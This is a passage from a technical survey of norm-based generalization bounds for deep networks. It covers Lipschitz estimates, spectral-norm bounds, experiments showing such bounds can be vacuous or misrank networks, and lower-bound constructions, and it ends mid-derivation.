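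The fluctuations disappear if the width goes to infinity before the depth does, but if the width stays fixed while the depth grows, the logarithm drifts down without limit and the vector shrinks to zero. The estimate of 5.3 for the norm of a ten-layer product is therefore good only when $h$ is much larger than $d$. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) finds that $d/h$ acts as an effective depth for a broad class of activation functions, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) notes that fluctuations can begin to dominate once depth is comparable to width.

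A single noise matrix concentrates better, relative to its norm, as it gets wider, but a product of random matrices does so only if its width grows faster than its depth. Any proof that controls the whole noisy product at once has to account for this condition.

### Measured Lipschitz constants

Random weights may be a poor guide to trained ones, since training could align the layers. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers bound it from above by the product of the layers' spectral norms and from below by the largest Jacobian norm at any sampled input.

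Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compared the product of norms with estimates of the true Lipschitz constant on several trained networks. For the smallest, a ReLU classifier for points in a square, they could also estimate the constant from a dense sample of a million inputs. The largest Jacobian norm was 136 on the training points and 144 on the dense sample. The product of norms was 389, so it was too large by a factor of less than three.

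For ResNet50, an image classifier with about fifty layers, the two estimates differed by about 40 orders of magnitude after training on ImageNet. The upper estimate was already about $10^{27}$ at initialization, an average factor of about 3.5 per layer.

The true constant could be anywhere between the two estimates. Khromov and Singh looked for inputs with larger Jacobians to see whether the lower estimate was badly wrong. For the smaller ResNet18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them into a million new inputs. This increased the norms by less than a factor of two. On CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the network raised the lower estimate only slightly. These results are good evidence about inputs that resemble the data, but the perturbation lemma covers every input of length at most $B$, and the searches don't prove a bound for all of them.

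Training raised both estimates. In a fully connected network with layers of 256 units, the lower estimate grew by a factor of 63 and the upper one by a factor of 66. Results about random weights therefore give little information about the size of the constant after training, even if much of the gap between the estimates exists before training.

Some upper estimates are better than the product of norms. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) explains that the product is a valid upper bound for any activation function that never increases distances, including one that flips signs. A ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1, which is a stronger property. LipSDP uses this property by solving a single optimization problem for all layers together, but this takes too much computation for large networks. ECLipsE-Fast, which needs less computation, goes through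 the layers in order, and each layer's calculation depends on the earlier layers.

Syed and Hu generalized ECLipsE-Fast and lowered its bounds. Their best bound was 67.6, down from 74.6, for a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, and 17.3, down from 18.8, for a small classifier trained on MNIST. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off across the field, where layer-by-layer spectral norms are quick to compute but can be loose when multiplied, while some scalable methods give tight estimates without a formal guarantee.

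Even the network's exact Lipschitz constant could not simply replace the product of norms in the generalization bounds, because the perturbation lemma concerns changes to the weights, and its proof depends on how every intermediate layer reacts to them. Bounds that use measured Jacobians need a different proof.

### Transformers with enforced Lipschitz constants

One can keep the Lipschitz constant small during training instead of measuring it afterward. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) did this for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. Standard self-attention, which combines information from different positions in a text, has no finite Lipschitz constant. They therefore rescaled the attention, removed the layer normalization and changed the residual connections to weighted averages. After every training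 step, they reduced any weight matrix norm that exceeded a fixed cap.

They measure weight matrices by a rescaled spectral norm, which equals the ordinary one for square matrices. They use the caps to compute a certified constant, a proven upper limit on how much the model can stretch differences between inputs. The table gives results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicts correctly.

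| Cap on weight norms | Certified constant | Accuracy | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (standard architecture) | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

The model with a constant of 10 was much less accurate than the standard one. To match the standard model, the modified architecture needed a cap of 16 and four times as much training text, and its certified constant then rose to $10^{264}$. Without a cap, it failed to train.

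Keeping the Lipschitz constant small hurts performance less in shallow networks. A three-layer transformer with a certified constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline, which Newhouse and colleagues caution may not be well tuned. They also trained two fully connected networks to the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45%, with constants of 15.2 and 7,618.8.

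The optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, accounts for part of this difference. The network with the smaller constant used Muon, which limits the spectral norm of each update, and a cap on the weights. The other used the more common AdamW with ordinary weight decay. In 2,400 training runs on CIFAR-10 and Shakespeare, Muon consistently reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

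The accurate large model probably does not stretch any difference by a factor of $10^{264}$. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, none of its activations exceeded 160, and Newhouse and colleagues conclude that it operates far from the worst case. Small activations do not prove a small Lipschitz constant, since two nearby inputs could still produce quite different outputs. But the certified constant combines the worst cases of each layer, and it grows rapidly with depth unless every weight norm is held to 1. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that progress may require a different architecture or "insight beyond a global Lipschitz bound".

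## What happens when the bounds are computed on trained networks?

A bound computed on a trained network can fail in three ways. It can be vacuous, it can rank networks wrongly by giving a larger value to the one with the smaller generalization gap, or it can scale wrongly, growing with the sample size, depth or width while the gap shrinks. One failure doesn't imply the others. A bound exactly a thousand times the true gap would be vacuous for nearly every network, but it would rank them all correctly and shrink at the right rate. The VC-dimension bound is also vacuous, yet it falls as $1/\sqrt m$, which is close to how test error often behaves. Experiments on norm-based bounds have found all three failures, although the first results were encouraging.

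### True and random labels

Bartlett and colleagues tested their bound on AlexNet. They trained it on CIFAR-10, without weight decay or normalization, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The gap between test and training error rose to about 0.3 when they used the true labels and 0.9 when they used random ones.

The product of spectral norms followed the generalization gap closely and was larger for the random labels. The overall length of the weight vector did not follow the gap. The product kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed this growth.

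Margins alone could not separate the two networks, since the distribution of margins over the training set looked similar for true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues therefore divided each margin by the quantities that accompany it in their theorem. Up to logarithms, the normalized margin is

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt m}{B\,R_w},$$

where $R_w$ is the spectral complexity and $B$ is here the root-mean-square length of the inputs. This is the reciprocal of the theorem's main term, so larger normalized margins mean a smaller bound.

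After this normalization, the network trained on true labels had clearly larger margins than the one trained on random labels. Other comparisons also came out sensibly:

- MNIST had much larger normalized margins than CIFAR-10, which is the harder task.
- With random labels, MNIST was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.
- CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, came out almost as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels. The network's test error on CIFAR-100 was also large.
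- Replacing the CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise that had the same means and covariances gave smaller margins than randomizing the labels.

The normalized margins stabilized during training even though the weights kept growing. Weight decay barely changed these margins, which is consistent with its small effect on test error.

This is evidence that spectral complexity responds to the difficulty of the data, but only in how it orders the cases, because the plots have rescaled axes and do not show whether the bound is below 1. The architecture and training settings were also fixed, so the experiment could not test how the bound changes with depth, width or sample size.

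### More data, larger bounds

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different amounts of MNIST data, using SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 and one example per update. They stopped each run when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The training margin loss at $\gamma=10$ was therefore at most 1% at every sample size, which made the runs comparable.

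| Quantity | Growth with $m$ | Effect of ten times more data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $m^{-0.43}$ | falls by a factor of 2.7 |
| Distance of the weights from initialization | at least $m^{0.4}$ | rises by a factor of 2.5 |
| Product of spectral norms | $m$ | rises by a factor of 10 |
| Both spectral bounds | at least $m^{0.68}$ | rise by a factor of 4.8 |

The last row gives the bounds of Bartlett and colleagues and of Neyshabur and colleagues, with the initial weights as the reference point. Both contain a factor $1/\sqrt m$, but they also contain a product of norms that grows in proportion to $m$, so the bounds increase with $m$. The older VC-dimension bound uses the parameter count instead of norms, so its numerator is constant for a fixed architecture and the bound decreases as $m$ grows.

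Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to remove this growth. Larger values of $\gamma$ did not remove it. The distance from initialization still increased with $m$ when they trained with a squared-error loss, under which the weights do not diverge. They also considered measuring distance from the centre of the region that SGD reaches, instead of from the initial weights. But two networks trained from the same initialization on separate datasets also ended up farther apart as $m$ grew, which means the region expands too.

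The choice of reference point does matter for width. In earlier work, the same two researchers found that the distance of the weights from the origin grows at least as fast as $\sqrt h$, while the distance from initialization does not grow with $h$. Measuring distance from the initial weights can therefore correct how a bound scales with width without correcting how it scales with sample size.

The experiment shows that spectral bounds can grow with $m$ in an ordinary classification task, with no label noise, while the test error falls steadily. It does not show that they always grow, because one example per update is an unusual setting, and Nagarajan and Kolter report that the bounds behave better with larger batches.

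### A linear classifier with noisy weights

Proofs that use two-sided uniform convergence limit the absolute difference between training and true error. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed a problem in which such proofs cannot give a useful bound, even with a better norm or a more exact description of the networks SGD produces.

Each input has two parts. The first is a short signal, $2yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The second is Gaussian noise in $D$ dimensions, with variance $32/D$ in each, so its squared length is about 32. The learner is a linear classifier that starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1. Its weights are then

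$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^m y_i\,z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the noise part of training example $i$. The classifier has learned the signal, and it has also stored the noise of every training example.

The table gives the score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total is a correct prediction. It assumes $D=1{,}000m$.

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
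| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about $-32$ | about $-28$ |

The test error is about 0.004% because the noise in a fresh example is almost perpendicular to the stored noise, so the signal determines the prediction. When the noise in a training example is negated, the stored noise pushes the prediction toward the wrong label and outweighs the signal, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong.

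The norm-based bound for linear classifiers is already poor here, and more data doesn't improve it. The weights have length about $6\sqrt m$, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margin is about 36, so $AB/(\gamma\sqrt m)$ is about 0.94 for every sample size.

Nagarajan and Kolter consider only the classifiers that the algorithm actually outputs, which rules out any better choice of class. A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction $\delta$ of all possible training sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Let $S$ be a random training set and $S'$ the same set with all its noise negated. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. If $\delta\le1/4$, each set has probability at least 3/4 of not being excluded, so the probability that neither is excluded is at least 1/2. The classifier trained on $S$ nearly always has a tiny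 true error and misclassifies all of $S'$, so there must be a pair $S,S'$ for which this holds and neither set is excluded.

The bound then has to cover the difference between that classifier's error on $S'$, which is 1, and its true error, which is at most $\epsilon$. The bound is therefore at least $1-\epsilon$, even though every classifier in the class has a true error of at most $\epsilon$. The theorem holds when $D$ exceeds $m$ by a logarithmic factor. For most training sets, it also applies to bounds that give each classifier its own value.

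The proof needs a two-sided bound, because in the bad case the true error is low and the error on the sample is high. A one-sided bound only prevents the true error from being much higher than the training error, so it would not have to cover that case. PAC-Bayes bounds look one-sided, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the usual ones are also nearly vacuous in this problem. They leave open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

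### Two spheres

In the second example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to classify which of two spheres an input lies on. The spheres are centered at the origin in 1,000 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.1. The training sets had $m$ points, with $m$ between 4,000 and 65,000, and the batch size was 64. Test error fell roughly as $m^{-0.5}$.

They then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points have the same distribution as the originals, since points are uniform on both spheres, but the network misclassified all of them at every sample size. In plots, the decision boundary bulges around each training point far enough to include the nearest point on the other sphere. Around newly sampled points, it mostly runs between the spheres.

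As in the linear problem, this makes two-sided uniform convergence nearly vacuous. The evidence here comes from measuring trained networks instead of from a formula for the learned weights. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD often produces such boundaries, which are simple on a large scale but have small fluctuations that depend on the training set.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, found a more specific cause: a ReLU network needs a bias to classify points by their radius. Without one, scaling an input by 1.1 also scales the output by 1.1. Moving a point to the outer sphere therefore changes its correct class but not the sign of its score, so the predicted class stays the same.

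In an analysis of infinitely wide networks whose only bias is on the output, moving a point from one sphere to the other rescales its score and adds a shift that depends on the bias and the training set. When the classes are equally common, accuracy on the moved points can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, and it jumps from one value to the next as the bias or the number of examples increases. Simulations on 100-dimensional spheres matched these predictions. A larger initial output bias also removed the effect in a network of width 1,000 trained with squared error.

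Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from data in which only the radius matters, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. Their conclusion weakens the sphere experiment as a guide to networks trained on photographs. It does not affect the theorem about linear classifiers, and it does not restore uniform convergence even for the spheres, because correct predictions on one suspicious dataset do not rule out failure on another.

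### One-sided bounds and surrogate predictors

Another reply is to accept the theorem and change what the bound must cover. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, studied linear regression with noisy labels, a few useful features and very many junk features. The smallest-norm predictor that fits the training data exactly also fits the noise, but its expected squared error on new data still approaches the lowest possible value, $\sigma^2$, the variance of the label noise.

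Two-sided uniform convergence fails here as well. Over all predictors with norm no larger than the learned one, the largest gap between training and true error grows without limit. Restricting the class to typical outputs of the algorithm still leaves a gap of at least $3\sigma^2$. For example, a predictor trained on a copy of the data with the junk features negated reproduces the label noise with the wrong sign on the original data. Its error there is therefore about $(2\sigma)^2=4\sigma^2$, while its true error is about $\sigma^2$.

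Zhou and colleagues point out that high training error with low true error is hardly a problem. They argue that Nagarajan and Kolter's test cannot rule out one-sided bounds, because whenever an algorithm's true error approaches the best possible value, one can collect its good outputs into a class for which the one-sided bound holds.

Explaining generalization with that class would be circular, since defining it requires knowing that the outputs are good. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only predictors with both zero training error and a small norm, and show that uniform convergence over these predictors explains why the smallest-norm one works. Both properties are needed. But their result is for Gaussian linear regression, and they agree that existing proofs essentially control the absolute difference.

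Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a different predictor. Let $\hat f$ be the learned predictor and $g$ a surrogate that exists only in the proof. Writing $L$ for true error and $\hat L$ for training error, the expected gap splits into three expected differences:

$$L(\hat f)-\hat L(\hat f)=\big[L(\hat f)-L(g)\big]+\big[L(g)-\hat L(g)\big]+\big[\hat L(g)-\hat L(\hat f)\big].$$

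Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. In linear regression, Negrea and colleagues take $g$ to be the predictor that the same algorithm would learn from noiseless labels. In a classification problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they construct $g$ by redrawing part of the training data at random, which discards a little of what the learner memorized.

For a deep network, the other two terms need separate arguments. Both replies use uniform convergence as one step of a proof about a carefully chosen class. Neither gives a reason to expect the existing spectral bounds to shrink with more data.

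### Thousands of networks

The experiments above varied the labels or the amount of data. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues held the data fixed and varied the training settings. They used three values for each of seven settings: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. The combinations gave $3^7=2{,}187$ convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Repetitions and a second dataset, SVHN, which contains images of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

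Each network trained until its cross-entropy loss, which is low when the network puts high probability on the correct labels, reached about 0.01. Without a common stopping point, the training loss would predict much of the generalization gap. Nearly all the networks had at least 99% training accuracy, but their generalization gaps varied widely.

The study scores a measure by Kendall's $\tau$, which is an average over all pairs of networks. A pair counts as $+1$ if the network with the larger measure also has the larger gap, and $-1$ if it has the smaller gap. A second score, $\Psi$, compares only networks that differ in a single setting, then averages over the seven settings with equal weight.

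| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ | Depth only | Width only | Learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | $-0.537$ | $-0.434$ | $-0.908$ | $-0.240$ | $-0.665$ |
| Number of parameters | $-0.175$ | $-0.154$ | $-0.909$ | $-0.171$ | 0 |
| Distance from initialization | $-0.263$ | $-0.341$ | 0.526 | $-0.166$ | $-0.718$ |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.049 |
| Sharpness, scaled to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.762 |

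The path norm multiplies the squared weights along every route from an input to an output, adds up these products and takes the square root. Sharpness is high if small changes to the weights can noticeably increase the training error.

The spectral bound did worse than chance for all seven settings. A $\tau$ of $-0.537$ means that it ordered about 77% of pairs wrongly, ignoring ties. When only depth changed, it scored almost the same as the number of parameters. Both measures rose with depth, while deeper networks in this study tended to have smaller generalization gaps. Using zero instead of the initial weights for the reference matrices improved the spectral scores, but they stayed negative.

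Norms can mislead about generalization even at a fixed depth. More dropout usually reduces the generalization gap, but in these networks it was associated with larger norms, and the spectral bound scored $-0.762$ for dropout.

These results are compatible with those of Bartlett and colleagues, who kept the settings fixed and changed the difficulty of the task. A measure can distinguish true labels from random ones and still rank two networks trained on the same data in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues regard random labels as an artificial change to the dataset and warn that correlations found with them may not hold in typical use. Comparisons between networks trained on the same data matter more to someone choosing between two architectures.

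### What an average can hide

When $\tau$ is computed over all pairs of networks, a measure can score well just by tracking depth. Jiang and colleagues consider a measure that orders networks perfectly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would reach $\tau=0.362$, nearly the score of the path norm, but its $\Psi$ would be only 0.11.

They also tested how much information each measure gives about the gap once one or two settings are known. The spectral bound was the most informative of the norm-based measures, and most of its information came from depth. The test ignores direction, so a measure that consistently ranks networks in the wrong order still counts as informative. One could reverse the spectral bound's ordering to make predictions, but the reversed quantity would no longer be an upper bound.

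Because $\Psi$ is still an average, a measure that is right for nine changes and always wrong for a tenth has an average error of only 10%, even though a theory that fails for the tenth change is incomplete. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, therefore looked at the worst case. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and sample sizes, and compared pairs that differed in one setting, with ten random seeds on each side. After discarding comparisons in which the difference in generalization gap was within the noise, they had 1.6 million evaluations of 24 measures.

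Every measure had at least one change of setting for which it predicted the wrong direction every time. Spectral measures also did poorly on average, as in the earlier study. The results varied by setting:

- **Sample size.** Most measures moved in the right direction. Some based on products of Frobenius norms increased with $m$, mainly in shallow, narrow networks such as those with two layers and a width of 8.
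- **Depth.** Many measures failed for most changes. On CIFAR-10, none did much better on average than a coin flip.
- **Width.** Only 328 of 4,000 comparisons survived the noise filter, because width hardly affected the gap in these networks. All measures had a worst-case error close to 100%.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

The last result disagrees with the strongly negative learning-rate score that Jiang and colleagues found for the spectral bound. Dziugaite and colleagues caution that the two studies are not directly comparable, because most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not, the ranges of settings differed, and the earlier study did not filter out noise. The correlation between a norm and the gap therefore depends partly on which networks were trained.

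Nagarajan and Kolter found bounds that grow with $m$, but the sample-size result shows that such growth is not typical. Shrinking as $m$ grows is still a weak requirement, since a bound that fell by 1% with ten times more data would meet it.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, looked at whole learning curves instead of the direction of change. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 examples from FashionMNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They focused on the path norm because it had been one of the more successful norm-based measures. They changed only the optimizer or the learning rate.

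| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm as the sample size grows |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | starts near $10^5$ and falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | near $10^{-1}$, with no consistent direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | starts at $10^5$ to $10^6$ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error hardly differed between the three. Dividing by the margin did not stabilize the curves. The path norm also kept changing after the networks reached 100% training accuracy. It fell slowly under SGD and rose under Adam at the same learning rate. When Zhang and Louis randomized a growing share of the labels, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate reversed the trend.

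Part of the explanation is that weights can grow without changing the predictor. In a network with normalization layers, which rescale the signal, multiplying a layer's weights by ten can leave every output the same. Zhang and Louis prove that, for such networks, training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same predictor at every step as a matching run with an exponentially increasing learning rate, even though the weights in the two runs can differ by orders of magnitude. Dividing by the margin cannot correct for this difference because both runs have the same margins.

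Measures from PAC-Bayes theory were less sensitive to training settings, but one that had performed well in the earlier studies took nearly the same values on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the test errors differed widely. Bartlett and colleagues' spectral complexity had at least separated MNIST from CIFAR-10.

*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), a benchmark for networks whose test data differ from their training data, still includes both the sum and the product of the layers' spectral norms. It estimates each norm from the weights flattened into a matrix, which for a convolutional layer can differ from the true spectral norm. For example, a $3\times3$ filter of ones has norm 3 when flattened into a single row, but the layer multiplies a constant image by 9 if the filter wraps around at the edges. Over ten such layers, the two products differ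 by a factor of $3^{10}=59{,}049$. The flattened estimates may still be useful for studying correlations, but a guaranteed bound needs the larger product.

In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) computed a recent norm-based bound by Galanti and colleagues on two ordinary classifiers.

| Network | Test error | Norm-based bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.50% | $3.1\times10^8$ % |
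| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 5.84% | $3.8\times10^{21}$ % |

The bound ranks the two networks correctly but is vacuous for both. Bazinet and colleagues attribute its size to the cross-entropy loss, which keeps increasing the weight norms during training. If the norms stayed the same and the bound shrank as $1/\sqrt m$, reducing it to 100% would take about $10^{13}$ times as many training examples for the MNIST network and $10^{39}$ times as many for ResNet18.

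## Could a sharper inequality make the bounds useful?

A sharper matrix inequality can remove the logarithm from the PAC-Bayesian bound, but the bound stays vacuous for networks of ordinary size. Most of the remaining looseness comes from other steps of the proof, and some of it is unavoidable for any proof that uses only the spectral norms.

### What an exact noise estimate leaves

If we put the true noise norm of a dense layer, about $2\sigma\sqrt h$, into the proof, the main term becomes, up to a constant,

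$$\sqrt{\frac{B^2\,d^2\,h\,\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2^2\,\sum_{i=1}^d r_i}{\gamma^2m}} .$$

For the ten-layer example network, whose stable ranks are 100, the bound is 45 instead of 136, the same as the VC-dimension bound. Reducing it to 1 would take 100 million training examples instead of 920 million. With all constants included, the Davidson–Szarek inequality already gives a bound of about 7,700, and an exact estimate would lower it to about 7,500.

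Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, work out how small this expression can get. A stable rank is at least 1, so the sum is at least $d$ and the term is at least

$$\frac B\gamma\Big(\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d^3h}{m}} .$$

With 50,000 examples and the factors in front of the root equal to 1, this exceeds 1 for any network of width 1,000 with four or more layers.

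The slow $1/\sqrt m$ rate is probably not an artifact either. *How many samples are needed to train a deep neural network?* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that the error of ReLU networks falls at this rate, rather than the faster $1/m$ usual for models with a fixed number of parameters.

We need lower bounds to find out whether the factors $h$, $d^2$ and $\sum r_i$ are necessary. A lower bound shows that some networks within the given norm limits can fit arbitrary labels on many points. No theorem that uses only those limits can then guarantee generalization from fewer examples.

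### One hidden layer

Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, proved such a result for networks $x\mapsto u^\top\phi(Wx)$ with $h$ hidden units and a single output. Suppose the output weights $u$ have length at most $a$ and the hidden layer has spectral norm at most $s$. A class of networks shatters a set of points with margin $\gamma$ if, however we split the points into two groups, some network in the class scores one group at least $\gamma$ above a threshold and the other at least $\gamma$ below it. The theorem states that these networks can shatter

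$$C\,\frac{(a\,s\,B)^2\,h}{\gamma^2}$$

points, where $C$ is a constant. The number of examples needed for learning, in the worst case over data distributions, is at least of this order, so it grows in proportion to the width.

Without the ReLU, the network would be a linear classifier with weights of length at most $as$, and the number would be $(asB/\gamma)^2$, with no factor $h$. The factor $h$ comes from the effect of the nonlinearity on a random matrix. A $1{,}000\times1{,}000$ matrix whose entries are $\pm1/\sqrt{1{,}000}$ with random signs has a spectral norm of about 2, because the signs largely cancel. Replacing every entry by its absolute value raises the norm to $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx32$.

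Vardi and colleagues turn this into a network as follows.

1. Take $N$ orthogonal inputs of length $B$, and assign each one a random column of $h$ signs.
2. Choose $W$ so that an input in the first group sends its own column, multiplied by a small number $\delta$, into the hidden layer. An input in the second group sends zero.
3. Give all output weights the same value, $a/\sqrt h$. For an input in the first group, about half of the hidden units receive $+\delta$ and half receive $-\delta$. The ReLU deletes the negative half, so the score is about $a\sqrt h\,\delta/2$. Without the ReLU, the two halves would nearly cancel.
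4. The matrix of signs has a spectral norm of only about $\sqrt h+\sqrt N$, so $\delta$ can be as large as $sB/(\sqrt h+\sqrt N)$.

For example, let $a=s=1$, $h=1{,}000$ and $N=4{,}000$. The sign matrix has norm about 95, and inputs in the first group score about $B/6$ while the rest score zero. A threshold halfway between these scores gives a margin of about $B/12$. A linear classifier with weights of length 1 can shatter only 144 orthogonal points with a margin of $B/12$. With ten times as many hidden units, the network can shatter ten times as many points, while the linear classifier's limit is still 144.

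Step 4 and the sharp noise estimates both use the fact that a dense random matrix has a much smaller spectral norm than the size of its entries might suggest. This fact helps the PAC-Bayesian proof by allowing more noise, but it also lets the network in the construction store thousands of labels while keeping a small spectral norm. A more accurate matrix inequality therefore cannot avoid this theorem's conclusion.

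The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The activation function must have a kink at zero, like the ReLU.
- The input dimension must be large. The construction needs at least as many coordinates as points, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.
- The number of shattered points given by the formula must exceed a constant times $1+s^2+h$. With $a=s=1$, this holds once $B/\gamma$ is larger than some constant.

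### Frobenius control

The hidden layer in the example has a small spectral norm but a large Frobenius norm, about 15 when half of the points are in the first group. Vardi and colleagues show that if the Frobenius norm is limited instead of the spectral norm, with $\lVert W\rVert_F\le s$, then $(asB/\gamma)^2$ examples are enough for any number of hidden units, up to a constant and a factor of $\ln^3m$.

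The reason is that under a Frobenius limit, the squared lengths of all the units' incoming weights must add up to at most $s^2$. The best way to match random signs is to give all of $s^2$ to a single unit, so a wide layer has no more capacity than one unit. A spectral limit instead lets all $h$ units have incoming weights of length $s$ at the same time, as long as they point in different directions.

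Earlier papers had proved this for the ReLU, without the factor $\ln^3m$. Vardi and colleagues extended it to other activation functions that are zero at zero and have a bounded slope. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) extends their result to deeper networks. Its bound is still independent of the width but depends strongly on the depth.

Since $\lVert W\rVert_F^2=r\lVert W\rVert_2^2$, we can compare the Frobenius result directly with the PAC-Bayesian bound. For a hidden layer with 1,000 units and stable rank 100, the factors $d^2h\sum r_i$ multiply to about 400,000, while the Frobenius result has 100 in their place. So for one hidden layer, the explicit factor $h$ is an artifact of the PAC-Bayesian proof, but the stable rank is not. The stable rank can be as large as $h$, and Vardi and colleagues' lower bound then applies.

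### When the spectral norm is enough

The construction fails if the activation is smooth enough, because a smooth function is nearly linear close to zero and the positive and negative halves cancel again. Vardi and colleagues prove width-independent bounds from the spectral norm alone for polynomials, some sigmoids and smoothed versions of the ReLU. But for one smoothed ReLU, the factor $sB$ in the bound is replaced by a factor of about 41,000 when $sB=3$, and this factor grows without limit as the function approaches the ReLU.

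Convolutional layers are a more practical exception. For one hidden layer with a single filter and a linear output, the required number of examples is

$$2\,O\,\frac{(asB)^2}{\gamma^2},$$

where $O$ is the largest number of filter positions that cover any one input coordinate. A $3\times3$ filter applied at every position has $O=9$, whatever the size of the image. Sharing the weights prevents the network from giving each point its own random column.

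If the network instead takes the maximum of the layer's outputs, the number of shattered points grows with $\ln h$, even though the spectral norm is fixed. A better proof could not remove this logarithm, because it is part of the learning problem.

### Lower bounds for deeper networks

Bartlett and colleagues derive their lower bound, which is proportional to the product of spectral norms, from the linear functions that such networks can compute. They also explain why a bound for ReLU networks cannot use the norm of the matrix product instead. Suppose $W_1$ sends a number $x$ to $(x,-x)$ and $W_2$ adds the two coordinates. The matrix product $W_2W_1$ is zero, but with a ReLU between the two layers the network computes $|x|$.

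Golowich and colleagues added the width to this lower bound. For networks of depth $d$ whose layers have limited spectral norms, they found data and a loss function for which the Rademacher complexity is at least of order

$$\frac{B\,\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt m}\prod_{i=1}^d\lVert W_i\rVert_2 ,$$

with each norm at its limit. With Frobenius norms in the product, the factor $\sqrt h$ disappears. They also cover the norms in between, which add up the $p$-th powers of the singular values and take the $p$-th root. The Frobenius norm has $p=2$, the spectral norm is the limit of large $p$, and the width factor is $h^{1/2-1/p}$ for every $p$ above 2. So of these norms, only the Frobenius norm and stronger ones can give width-independent bounds. Beyond one layer, however, their construction needs an activation function that does not act on each unit separately, so it does not directly describe ReLU networks.

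Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, gave an earlier construction that does shatter points with ReLU networks. The first layer has one hidden unit for each point, which is active only for that point. The second layer adds up the units for the points that should get a high score, and all later layers pass the result on. We can move scale between layers in a ReLU network, so we can spread the large norms of the first two layers over the whole network.

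Ten-layer networks with a Frobenius norm of 4 per layer can then separate any subset of the 65,536 vectors with sixteen entries of $\pm1$ from the rest, where each vector also has a constant entry of 1 for the biases. The product of the norms is about a million. More generally, the number of points that networks can separate in every possible way grows almost in proportion to the product of Frobenius norms, and therefore exponentially with depth if we limit only the norm per layer. The upper bounds grow with the square of the product, so a gap remains between them and this lower bound.

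### What Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir achieve on depth

The 2015 paper also gave an upper bound, which contains the product of Frobenius norms and an additional factor of about $2^d$. That factor comes from peeling, a technique that removes one layer at a time and bounds the complexity of the network by that of the remaining, shallower network. Removing a ReLU layer multiplies the bound by 2, so removing ten multiplies it by about 1,000.

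Golowich and colleagues reduced $2^d$ to roughly $\sqrt d$ by peeling inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, Jensen's inequality bounds $m$ times the Rademacher complexity by

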